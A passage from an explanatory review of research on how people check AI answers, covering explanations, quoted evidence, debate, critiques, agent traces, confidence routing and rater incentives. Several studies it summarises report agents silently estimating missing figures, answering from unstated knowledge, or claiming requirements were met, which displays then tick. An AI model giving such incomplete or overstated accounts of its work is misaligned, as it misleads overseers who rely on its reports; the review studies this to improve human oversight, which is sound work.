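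Suppose a supplier is right on 75 per cent of two-option questions, Ben alone is right on 65 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. The supplied answer is then right 85 per cent of the time when they agree and 62 per cent of the time when they disagree. If Ben knows nothing else, he should accept the supplied answer in both cases, so answering first doesn't change his verdict. He should overrule the supplier only on questions where he is more likely than the supplier to be right.

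Ben's first answer can still help an expert choose which supplied answers to check. An expert who read only the supplied answers that differ from Ben's would read 43 per cent of them all and find 65 per cent of the errors. If Ben were guessing, those answers would contain no more than 43 per cent of the errors, and the expert would do no better than by choosing the same number at random.

Requiring a first answer therefore makes most sense when lay people can do clearly better than chance with a search engine and someone, such as a developer looking for a model's mistakes, needs a judgment that doesn't depend on the supplier. It also makes sense when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one and checkers have time for both stages. It is a poor choice when people can only guess, or when the supplier is much more accurate than they are and the aim is to get as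 many right answers as possible.

The researcher should record the person's first answer and confidence before revealing anything, and score the first and final answers separately. The first stage should also allow "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports that people become much less willing to give that response once they have AI advice. After the reveal, it helps to ask where the person's reasoning and the supplied rationale disagree. If Ben had chosen A because a withdrawal must arrive before it takes effect, he could compare that reason with the rationale for B and look up the point on which they conflict.

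The checker doesn't have to make the final decision. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models without seeing an AI's verdicts on the same sentences. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time and the majority vote of the people 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

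## Choosing what to show with the answer

Whether or not Ben answers first, he eventually sees answer B, and someone has to decide what to show him with it. He could see only the letter B, or the letter with its rationale. He could see quotations from legal websites, with no opinion about what they imply. He could see one argument for A and another for B, or a critique that points out a possible mistake in B.

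### Several displays for the same sentences

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose raters checked sentences written by Gemini, tested most of these options on the same material. They trained a fact-checking assistant based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. The assistant lists the factual claims in a sentence and searches the web for pages that support or contradict each one. It then quotes short passages from those pages, explains what they show and gives a verdict. The researchers could show one group all of this and hide parts of it from others.

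Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, judged whether sentences were accurate. A typical sentence, from an answer about why lakes turn green, might be that certain nutrients fertilise algae. One group worked without the assistant, and each of the others saw a different selection from its output. Everyone could search the web.

The table covers six of the groups and the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. "AI right" and "AI wrong" refer to whether the assistant's verdict on a sentence was correct, even for the groups that never saw the verdict. The assistant was right on 60.5 per cent of these sentences.

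| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Verdict only | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
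| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The 45 per cent is an estimate from the other figures in its row. The paper also has a figure of 69.3 per cent for the unaided raters, but only 67.3 fits the split between right and wrong verdicts.)

Only the quoted evidence clearly improved average accuracy. It helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when the assistant was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the assistant was right, but raters over-relied on it when it was wrong, and on those sentences they did about 16 points worse than people with no assistant.

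Raters agreed with the assistant more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The gap was 33 percentage points for unaided raters, who never saw its verdicts, 43 for raters who saw the quoted evidence, and about 31 for raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts. So the evidence made raters better at telling the assistant's right verdicts from its wrong ones, and adding the reasoning and verdicts removed that benefit.

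### A bare verdict

If Ben sees only a verdict, he learns what the source believes. The verdict is quick to read, and it is useful if he knows how often that source is right. He can't be swayed by a supporting argument, but he also has nothing to check.

In the Gemini test, seeing only the verdict made raters more accurate when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, they did slightly worse than unaided raters, but the difference could have been due to chance.

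Even with a confidence score to tell them when to be careful, raters who saw the assistant's verdict did significantly worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. On these 280 sentences the score was never above 62 per cent, which should hardly sway someone who can get two-thirds of them right alone. The scores were fairly accurate, and the researchers explained that raters could read them as the chance that the verdict was right.

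### A rationale

A rationale shows Ben which steps the answer depends on, so he can look each one up and may notice if two conflict. But it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared an AI's explanations with the text they were about. They recruited 162 people online to check 15 short answers about three popular science articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found. A small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote all the answers, and the researchers asked it for some plausible but incorrect ones so that 30 per cent would be wrong.

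One group could read the full article. A second saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer. The third saw only the same model's explanation, written after the researchers asked it to justify the answer. The instructions said that "a different AI" would check the answer, which may have made the explanation seem more independent than it was.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
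| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct verdicts | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

(The times cover only correct verdicts. The last two rows are estimates from the averages above them.)

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. But people who read the explanations accepted about 60 per cent of the wrong answers, more than twice the share that people with the article accepted. They were just as confident in their verdicts as the other groups. They also gave the AI that produced the answers a higher trust rating, 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among people with the article.

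All three groups had a d-prime of about 1.8 to 2.0, so they were almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The explanations seem mainly to have made people more willing to accept an answer. They might have done more harm if the model had always justified the answer as instructed, but for some wrong answers it explained why the answer was incorrect.

Whether this readiness matters depends on how often the answers are right. If 95 per cent of them had been right and the acceptance rates had stayed the same, people would have given the correct verdict 95 per cent of the time with explanations, 90 per cent with the article and 84 per cent with the paragraphs.

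The Gemini test has a similar threshold, at the point where the assistant is right about three-quarters of the time. Above it, raters shown the assistant's reasoning and verdicts would be more accurate than raters shown only the evidence, if the effects on right and wrong verdicts stayed the same. An employer who has a reliable model and wants as many correct verdicts as possible can therefore reasonably show its reasoning and verdicts, but one who wants people to find the model's mistakes should hold these back at least until they have looked at the sources.

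### Passages without a verdict

Quoted passages save the checker some searching but still let the checker draw the conclusion. Irons and colleagues use this distinction to explain their results. Earlier research on automation found that people usually benefit when a machine gathers information for them, but become worse at noticing errors when it also recommends a decision.

Passages can help even when the assistant that chose them reached the wrong conclusion, because it might have found the right page and then misread it. Jain and colleagues suggest this is one reason raters with the quoted evidence did no worse on the sentences the assistant got wrong.

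Someone still has to choose the passages well. In the Gemini test, raw search results made almost no difference to accuracy, and raters who saw only those results took longer than any other group. Accuracy improved when the assistant also picked out the relevant quotations.

How the passages are chosen also affects what the checker can learn. Jain and colleagues' assistant looked for pages that supported each claim and pages that contradicted it. Irons and colleagues used a simpler program that looked for paragraphs with the same words as the answer. If someone used that program on the rationale for B, it would probably find several accurate statements of the postal rule, because the rationale mentions posting and acceptance. Ben would then have real quotations from good sources that all agreed with the rationale, but he still wouldn't know that withdrawals follow a different rule.

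A real quotation can also mislead if someone has shortened it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used a claim that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The claim misquoted a professor, who had said that only a badly placed windmill might never repay that energy, and that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. A checker needs enough of the surrounding text to notice a missing condition like this, and preferably a link to the whole page.

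People who choose passages for lay checkers should also say where each one comes from, because otherwise the checkers may rely on much worse clues. Warren and colleagues withheld the names of the sources, and participants tried to judge the passages' reliability from the format, the language and especially the statistics. Some seem to have taken numbers as a sign that a source was respectable.

Short passages work best when the answer is in one place. Irons and colleagues found no clear differences in accuracy between their groups on simple answers, such as the location of a study. On answers that combined several points, such as a list of threats to an animal, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the AI's explanation. People with the three paragraphs scored in between. They accepted fewer of these answers than people with the article did, perhaps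 because they rejected answers that the paragraphs didn't fully confirm.

The two studies found different effects on time. Irons and colleagues' participants were faster with passages than with the full article, but every kind of help slowed Jain and colleagues' raters. This is probably because the passages in the first study replaced a longer text, whereas those in the second were extra reading for people who could already search the web.

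### Explanations with the source beside them

In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people given an explanation could not look at the article. The explanation might do less harm when the evidence is easy to consult, and Warren and colleagues' results seem to support this.

In one study, 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Each verdict came with a confidence score and two evidence documents that people could open with a click. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got neither. For each claim, people chose either to use the AI's verdict or to "do more research".

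The groups used the wrong verdicts 32 to 39 per cent of the time and the right ones 71 to 76 per cent of the time. The explanations did not significantly change either rate. But people read less evidence when they had an explanation. About 83 per cent of those without one opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those with one.

This conflicts with the Gemini test, in which people saw the quoted evidence and still over-relied on the reasoning and verdicts. Si and colleagues' experiment also suggests that seeing the evidence doesn't prevent over-reliance, since people given both the paragraphs and a wrong explanation did worse than people given only the paragraphs, although the groups were small.

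The findings conflict partly because the researchers made different comparisons. Warren and colleagues showed every group the AI's verdict, so they could measure whether an explanation adds to the harm from a wrong verdict, but not how much harm the verdict itself does. Jain and colleagues compared their groups with people who saw nothing from the AI.

The two studies also gave people different choices. In Warren and colleagues' study, someone who thought a claim was probably true but wanted to be sure could choose "do more research", which counted as not relying on the AI. Jain and colleagues asked their raters to avoid skipping sentences, so most of them had to commit to an answer. Warren and colleagues had originally asked people whether each claim was true or false, but they changed the question after three trial sessions because people concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention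 to the AI.

It's still unclear whether showing evidence with an explanation makes the explanation safe. A researcher who wants to show both should include a group that sees only the evidence, and should ask all participants to judge the answer itself.

### Sending people only the doubtful answers

Jain and colleagues chose their 280 sentences as part of a method for dividing work between the AI and people. For each sentence, they ran the assistant 50 times, discarded outputs with formatting errors and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of the 33 remaining outputs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 61 per cent.

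The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62 per cent and sent the other sentences, about 15 per cent of the total, to people. This raised accuracy from 87.7 per cent for the AI alone to 89.3 per cent.

In a further round, 264 people rated the 280 doubtful sentences with the quoted evidence shown. Their majority vote was right on about 237 sentences (84.5 per cent), whereas the AI alone was right on about 169. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent.

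However, this round was open to people who had taken part before, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Later results make this likely. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, their individual unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3 to 74.1 per cent. The quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference. Combining the AI's verdicts with majority votes gave 90.3 per cent accuracy with unaided raters and 90.5 per cent with raters who had the evidence.

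Showing practised raters the assistant's full output with its confidence score lowered their accuracy from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. They had probably learned to find good pages for themselves, so the assistant had less to add, though the study didn't test this. Following it could also reduce their accuracy more than a beginner's. Anyone who employs the same checkers for months should keep testing them with and without the display, because a display that helps beginners may become useless or harmful as they gain experience.

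Routing by confidence also keeps some mistakes from reaching checkers, and better displays can't fix that. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and people never saw about 125 of them because the AI's confidence on those sentences was above the cutoff. A developer who wants to catch such mistakes must also send checkers some of the answers above the cutoff.

The Gemini responses in this study date from late 2023 and early 2024. Most of the sentences also stated things a person can simply look up, unlike the contract question.

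### Arguments for both sides

An argument for A could help Ben learn what the rationale for B leaves out. But if B were right, a persuasive case against it could make a settled question seem open.

Researchers have tested this on people mostly with reading comprehension, where the advisers have read a long story and the judge hasn't. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave judges one written argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate, but passages a person had selected from the story did. A follow-up by the same group added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either.

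Michael and colleagues got better results the following year. Their judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story, and could ask questions. They chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate between two people, and 74 per cent of the time after a consultancy with a single adviser. In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had neither the story nor any arguments.

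Jain and colleagues read this literature as showing that debate helps when the advisers have information that the judge lacks, and does little otherwise. That can't be the whole explanation, since Parrish and colleagues' judges hadn't read the full story either. But it limits what we can conclude about people with a search engine. Ben can open the same legal websites as his advisers, but he lacks the training to understand them, whereas a quotation from a story takes no training to understand.

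The Gemini test was closer to Ben's situation because raters could search for themselves. One group saw two full outputs from the assistant, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters scored 64.9 per cent, not significantly different from unaided raters but significantly worse than raters who saw only the quoted evidence. Seeing both outputs kept raters from over-relying on the assistant, but it didn't help them when the assistant was right.

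This was a weak version of debate. The researchers hadn't trained the assistant to argue for both sides, and neither output was a reply to the other. Raters also had twice as much text to read as in any other display, so they may have ignored much of it.

### Why consultancy is a weak comparison

Michael and colleagues found that adding an opponent made a 10-point difference when an adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, by contrast, advisers choose their own side, and a good adviser usually argues for the right answer.

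An example with invented acceptance rates shows how much this matters. Suppose judges believe a consultant 90 per cent of the time when it is right and 42 per cent when it is wrong. If the consultant is right half the time, the judges choose the right answer 74 per cent of the time, as in Michael and colleagues' experiment. If the consultant instead chooses its own side and is right 95 per cent of the time, judges with the same acceptance rates choose the right answer 88 per cent of the time.

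A debate always has one adviser on each side, whichever answer the model prefers, so improving the model's knowledge doesn't change the mix of right and wrong arguments. If debate still scored 84 per cent, open consultancy would beat it whenever the consultant was right more than about 81 per cent of the time. Judges who knew the consultant was usually right would probably believe it more often and score even higher. If they always believed it, they would score 95 per cent.

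Debate might still be better for finding the model's mistakes. In this example, judges reject only 58 per cent of the consultant's wrong answers. If debate were 84 per cent accurate on the same questions, it would expose many more. Kenton and colleagues found some support for this with AI judges. When the models chose which answer to argue for, the judges believed the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy.

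But debate may work less well on those questions, because a model that prefers the wrong answer may be unable to give the best argument for the right one. In the contract example, a model that applies the postal rule to withdrawals may argue badly for A. A fair test with people would use the same questions for debate and open consultancy, report how often the model preferred the right answer, and give separate results for the questions where it didn't.

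### A critique

A critique gives Ben a specific objection to check, such as that a posted withdrawal takes effect only when it arrives. He can look that up in a few minutes. This uses the advantage that Nie and colleagues measured with an AI checker, which was much better at judging one proposed error than a whole solution.

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models to criticise summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that had been planted to mislead readers. Summaries are a favourable case because a reader can check the critique against the original text.

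McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. In *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (2024), CriticGPT found more bugs than people did alone, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People who worked with it reported fewer imaginary bugs than it did by itself. Jain and colleagues note that these human-AI teams still didn't outperform the AI. The reviewers could read code, so the study doesn't show how well lay people would judge the objections.

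False objections matter because an AI can object to almost any answer. Suppose that 80 of 100 supplied answers are right, and that a critic objects to 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 24 of the 80 right ones. If Ben rejects every answer the critic objects to, he gives the correct verdict on 72, fewer than the 80 he would get by accepting every answer. If he can check the objections and correctly judges four out of five of both the sound and the mistaken ones, he gets 88 right. So critiques are most useful when each objection points to something a lay person can confirm, such as a passage, a calculation or a test.

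The absence of a critique can mislead too. If the critic flags no error in B, Ben may take that as approval, but this critic misses one wrong answer in five. It may miss more when the same model wrote the answer, because a gap in the model's knowledge of the rule could cause both the error and the failure to catch it.

### A record of the steps taken

Some answers now come from agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as visiting websites and filling in search forms. An agent can show a trace, a record of those steps, so a checker can see where a figure came from. But a full trace can be very long, and a summary can hide the step that went wrong.

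*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems in three experiments, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, people worked with an agent that showed its actions, summaries of them and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

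In the second experiment, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the main steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist showed which requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed. People recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the checklist. Each format came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

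The rationale for B is reasonable in the same way. It covers the offer, then the withdrawal, then the acceptance, which is the order a lawyer might use, but the reasoning within one of those steps is wrong.

For the third experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that linked the checklist to the full trace. People who recognised a wrong answer took 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77 per cent compared with 73 per cent for the ordinary trace. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 without it. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to this. The display ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed to have met it.

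In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) gave checkers the live web pages that an agent had relied on, with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted. In one case, the agent had looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A person could see the wrong place name on the page, correct it and get new results without starting again.

Fourteen people used this display for some tasks, and an ordinary list of links with the agent's answer for others. They had to submit the correct answer themselves, and could use other websites. When they succeeded, they took 130 seconds on average with the live pages and 168 with the links. They were right 82 per cent of the time with the live pages and 75 per cent with the links, a difference that could be due to chance. Their confidence differed much more clearly, at 6.1 out of 7 with the live pages and 4.8 with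 the links. Some people checked that the agent had taken the expected actions but didn't look closely at whether it had carried them out correctly.

Both studies are small, but in each the better display saved time and raised confidence without clearly improving accuracy. A designer who measures only speed and satisfaction could easily mistake these gains for more accurate checking.

It may help to show what the agent didn't do. Participants in the aquarium study's follow-up liked seeing which information the agent had failed to find and which assumptions it had made instead. In a simpler example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent was asked for the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia and answered from "domain knowledge" rather than from any page it had visited. A display of that answer's source pages would be empty, which any lay checker could notice.

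## Getting people to check at all

A display that leads straight to the evidence doesn't help someone who doesn't look at it. Ben could find out in a few minutes whether a posted withdrawal takes effect before it arrives, but he may accept B without checking because he trusts the supplier or has forty more questions to answer. Enabling people to check and getting them to do it are separate problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

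### What makes people check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance, which researchers have often explained as a bias or misplaced trust, is partly a choice about effort. Someone who has an AI's answer can do the task alone, verify the answer or accept it, and accepting takes almost no effort. In this account, people weigh the effort of each option against what they expect to gain, though not always consciously. They should therefore check more when checking becomes easier or being right matters more to them.

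The account also offers a reason why explanations had so rarely reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments. Following an AI's argument about a passage takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so the argument doesn't make checking easier.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people, using mazes with four exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a line tracing the AI's route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. This measure doesn't show whether those people would have done better alone.

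The first experiment varied maze size. When people saw only the AI's choice, they accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones. Adding the line made no clear difference on small or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on the largest, where solving the maze alone took the most effort. The researchers had predicted that the line would help on medium mazes too, so the results only partly support their account.

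The next two experiments varied how hard the explanations were to check. Some people got the route in words ("left, up, right, up") and had to trace it through the maze themselves. Other versions made mistakes more obvious by ending the line at the wall or turning it blue beyond that point. The easier an explanation was to check, the more it reduced over-reliance. In the fourth experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer paid more. In the fifth, they put a higher cash value on explanations that were easier to use or came with harder mazes.

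These were very favourable conditions for checking. Every wrong route crossed a wall, so anyone could find the mistake by following the line carefully, without special knowledge. The rationale for B has no such visible flaw.

### Which explanations make checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) claims more generally that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. An accurate account of how the AI reached its answer isn't enough if it doesn't help them do that.

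Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments, looking for cases where people with AI advice did better than both people alone and the AI alone. All five results in which the explanation let people verify the AI's answer showed this gain. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people also did better than both when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already published when they sorted them.

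The same kind of explanation can pass this test on one question and fail it on another. If a trusted source says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, highlighting that sentence is enough to verify his birthplace. Highlighting the praise in a film review isn't enough to verify that the reviewer liked the film, because the review may end by calling it terrible. Quoting the postal rule to Ben has the same weakness.

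An AI may give a right answer with a faulty explanation, so a person who finds the fault may wrongly reject the answer. A more careful person would have to do the task from scratch to find out whether the answer is right, and would save no time.

In experiments by Si and colleagues and by Irons and colleagues, short explanations saved time but hid errors. The explanations made it quicker to reach a verdict but no easier to verify the answer, so these results don't conflict with the argument as they first seem to. People who had only the explanation had nothing else to test it against, whereas someone checking an AI's route through a maze can see the walls whatever route it draws.

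A better measure of how much work verification takes is the number of wrong answers people catch in an hour. At the speeds and acceptance rates in Irons and colleagues' study, people would catch about 17 an hour with either the full article or the AI's explanation, and about 26 with the three selected paragraphs. These are rough estimates, because the published times cover only correct verdicts. By this estimate, the explanation wouldn't help people catch wrong answers any faster than the article would, although they got through answers almost twice as fast with it. With the explanation, they would also let through about 25 wrong answers an hour, compared with 6 with the article.

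On this reading, the two experiments fit Fok and Weld's argument. But anyone who uses the argument to choose a display should measure how many errors people catch before deciding that an explanation is verifiable. Otherwise, they may end up calling any explanation "verifiable" just because it worked.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking is worthwhile when the loss it prevents, by catching wrong answers, exceeds the loss it causes, by rejecting right ones, plus the cost of the check itself. Before that cost, the value of a check is:

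(chance the answer is wrong × share of wrong answers caught × loss from accepting a wrong answer) − (chance the answer is right × share of right answers rejected × loss from rejecting a right answer)

In this example with invented figures, Ben checks answers to two-option questions. Accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one costs £10. He catches 40 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 5 per cent of right ones.

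| | Supplier right 75% of the time | Supplier right 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss prevented by catching wrong answers | 100p | 20p |
| Loss caused by rejecting right answers | 37.5p | 47.5p |
| Value of a check before its cost | 62.5p | −27.5p |

With the weaker supplier, a check is worth about £0.63. If Ben's time is worth £15 an hour, he should check only if it takes less than two and a half minutes. With the better supplier, a check is worth minus £0.28, so he would do better not to check even if checking took no time. The value of a check reaches zero when the supplier is right about 89 per cent of the time.

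The result changes if the two mistakes have different costs. If accepting a wrong answer about a lease would cost £200 and rejecting a right one would still cost £10, checking an answer from the better supplier is worth about £3.53, or 14 minutes of Ben's time.

Accepting an answer unchecked can be sensible even if the answer turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld call reliance *outcome-graded* if we judge it by whether the AI was right on that occasion, and *strategy-graded* if we judge it by who was more likely to be right. In their example, a person is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts one of the AI's rare mistakes, they have over-relied by the outcome-graded standard but not by the strategy-graded one.

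The simple rule leaves out one benefit of checking, learning how reliable the supplier is. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) includes this benefit in a computer simulation. The simulated users got accurate feedback on the AI only when they verified its answers, and otherwise got a noisier and more optimistic impression. When they could also see others accepting answers unchecked, and were influenced to do the same, an index of over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. No people took part, so the simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions. But it suggests occasionally checking answers that would go unchecked under the rule, because someone who never checks won't notice if the supplier gets worse.

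### What people do when nobody makes them check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded which web pages 199 people opened while answering six multiple-choice questions. Each question began with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and the researchers arranged for three of the six answers to be right. People could ask the chatbot further questions, click a button to search Google, or use any other source.

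On a typical question, about 63 per cent of people opened at least one page. The median number of ordinary web pages opened, excluding chatbots and AI-written summaries, was one. Sessions took about 20 minutes on average, including a tutorial and questionnaires, so people spent at most about three minutes on each question. Only 1 per cent of the ordinary pages they opened came from links in the chatbot's answers.

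Whether someone checked depended mostly on the person. The 199 participants also described in their own words how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, so their accounts can be compared with the log.

| | Every time | Sometimes | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opened an ordinary web page, from the log | 82 | 54 | 63 |
| Checked the chatbot's answers, from their own descriptions | 33 | 115 | 51 did not mention checking |

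Most people said they checked only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. But according to the log, nearly three-quarters opened ordinary pages either for every question or for none. The two measures differ slightly, since people could also check with another AI, but the contrast is a good reason to doubt people's descriptions of how they check.

People were also no more likely to open other pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They opened a larger number of ordinary pages when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but that belief also led them to reject right answers.

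Some people checked the chatbot's answer only by asking the chatbot again, which didn't give them an independent source. Going by the published percentages, about 29 of the 199 people sent it messages but never opened another page. People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to message this one and less likely to look elsewhere.

Opening more ordinary pages didn't predict more accurate answers, partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web pages disagree. One question was which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but many pages give Asian elephants, which passed the test in 2006. A quick search could therefore seem to confirm the chatbot's mistake.

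People who consulted other AI systems more often were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues recommend consulting them. But people were no more accurate on the questions where they opened more AI pages than usual, so those who consult several AI systems may just be better at such questions.

This experiment probably overstates how much people check in ordinary life. Participants knew a browser extension was recording them, and they had a search button next to every question. Many others dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension.

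### What people say they do

Surveys suggest that checking is much more common. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, most of them young and highly educated, and 84.6 per cent said they cross-checked AI answers against other sources. People typically named one source, and Google was the most common.

This doesn't mean that they check 85 per cent of answers, since someone who checks one answer in fifty could truthfully say that they cross-check. Oyemike and colleagues also warn that people may overstate careful habits such as cross-checking.

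The survey weakly supports the idea that people are less likely to check when checking takes more time or money. Among people who complained of slow loading or needing a stronger internet signal, 80.7 per cent said they checked, compared with 87.2 per cent of the others. That difference could be due to chance, but opening another page does take longer on a poor connection, and may cost more.

People with relevant skills also seem to favour checks that take little effort. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts by researchers who had used AI to write code, each describing one task. About 53 per cent mentioned running the code, 3 per cent automated tests and 2 per cent review by another person. Running code will quickly reveal a crash but may not reveal a wrong formula. The researchers' confidence in their own evaluation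 was not reliably related to the methods they described. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves, so an employer shouldn't treat a rater's confidence as evidence that the rater has checked.

### Getting paid raters to check

Raters do the work of checking, but their employer usually bears the loss when they accept a wrong answer. A rater paid a flat fee per answer earns the most by accepting everything quickly. An employer can encourage checking by changing what raters earn, how long they must spend on each answer, or how hard each check is.

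Paying people for right verdicts worked in the mazes, where those who looked carefully could find the mistake. It seems to have made little difference in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. Judging by the published averages, later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer, scored about the same as earlier ones, who had no bonus. The two groups' instructions also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus. But participants were already spending about 20 minutes researching each question, so lack of ability was probably a bigger problem than lack of motivation.

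An accuracy bonus can also be a weaker incentive to check than it looks. With Ben's hypothetical error rates and a supplier that is right 75 per cent of the time, a $15 bonus would raise his expected earnings by only 94 cents per check. If the supplier were right 95 per cent of the time, he would earn more by accepting every answer without checking.

**Planting errors and paying for those found.** An employer can mix answers known to be wrong with the real ones and pay raters for each planted error they catch. This is most useful when the supplier is usually right, because a careful rater and one who doesn't check would otherwise give nearly the same verdicts.

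Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are planted errors and the other 80 are known to be right. Ben earns £10 for each planted error he catches and loses £3 for each right answer he rejects. If he checks as well as he did before, he catches 8 errors and wrongly rejects 4 right answers, which earns him £68. Accepting everything earns him nothing, and rejecting everything costs him £40. Without the penalty, he could collect £200 by rejecting every answer without reading it.

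The £68 works out at 68p per answer, which pays for less than three minutes of checking at £15 an hour. The reward would have to be several times larger for questions that need a 20-minute search.

The case for planting errors rests on this arithmetic and on indirect evidence. The maze experiments show that people respond to rewards, and research on rare targets suggests that making errors more common helps people notice them. Neither shows that lay raters paid this way catch more of a model's real mistakes. If the planted errors are cruder than the real ones, raters may learn to look only for crude errors.

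An employer can use planted errors to find out whether raters miss errors because they aren't trying hard enough or because they can't spot them. The employer could offer half of the raters a generous reward for catching the planted errors and compare how many each half catches. If the reward makes no difference, more money probably won't help, and the raters need better evidence or more training.

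**Setting a minimum time.** If the next question won't appear for five minutes, Ben saves no time by accepting the answer at once. The best evidence for this is Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, but its main results don't separate a compulsory wait from the other two slower designs. A rater can also spend the five minutes doing something else, and even one who searches the whole time may not know what to look for.

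**Giving raters smaller claims** reduces the effort of each check instead of raising the reward. The maze experiments support this approach indirectly, because explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to check. The sub-questions in Xu and colleagues' experiment are weaker evidence, because hiding the model's answers may have mattered more than splitting up the task.

The wording of each claim also matters. An employer might split the rationale for B into three claims: a seller can withdraw an offer before acceptance, a letter takes effect when posted under the postal rule, and this seller posted the withdrawal before the buyer posted the acceptance. Ben could easily approve all three, because most pages about the postal rule appear to support the second one. If the second claim were instead "a letter withdrawing an offer takes effect when posted", a short search would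 show him that it is false.

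## Training models on comparisons instead of written answers

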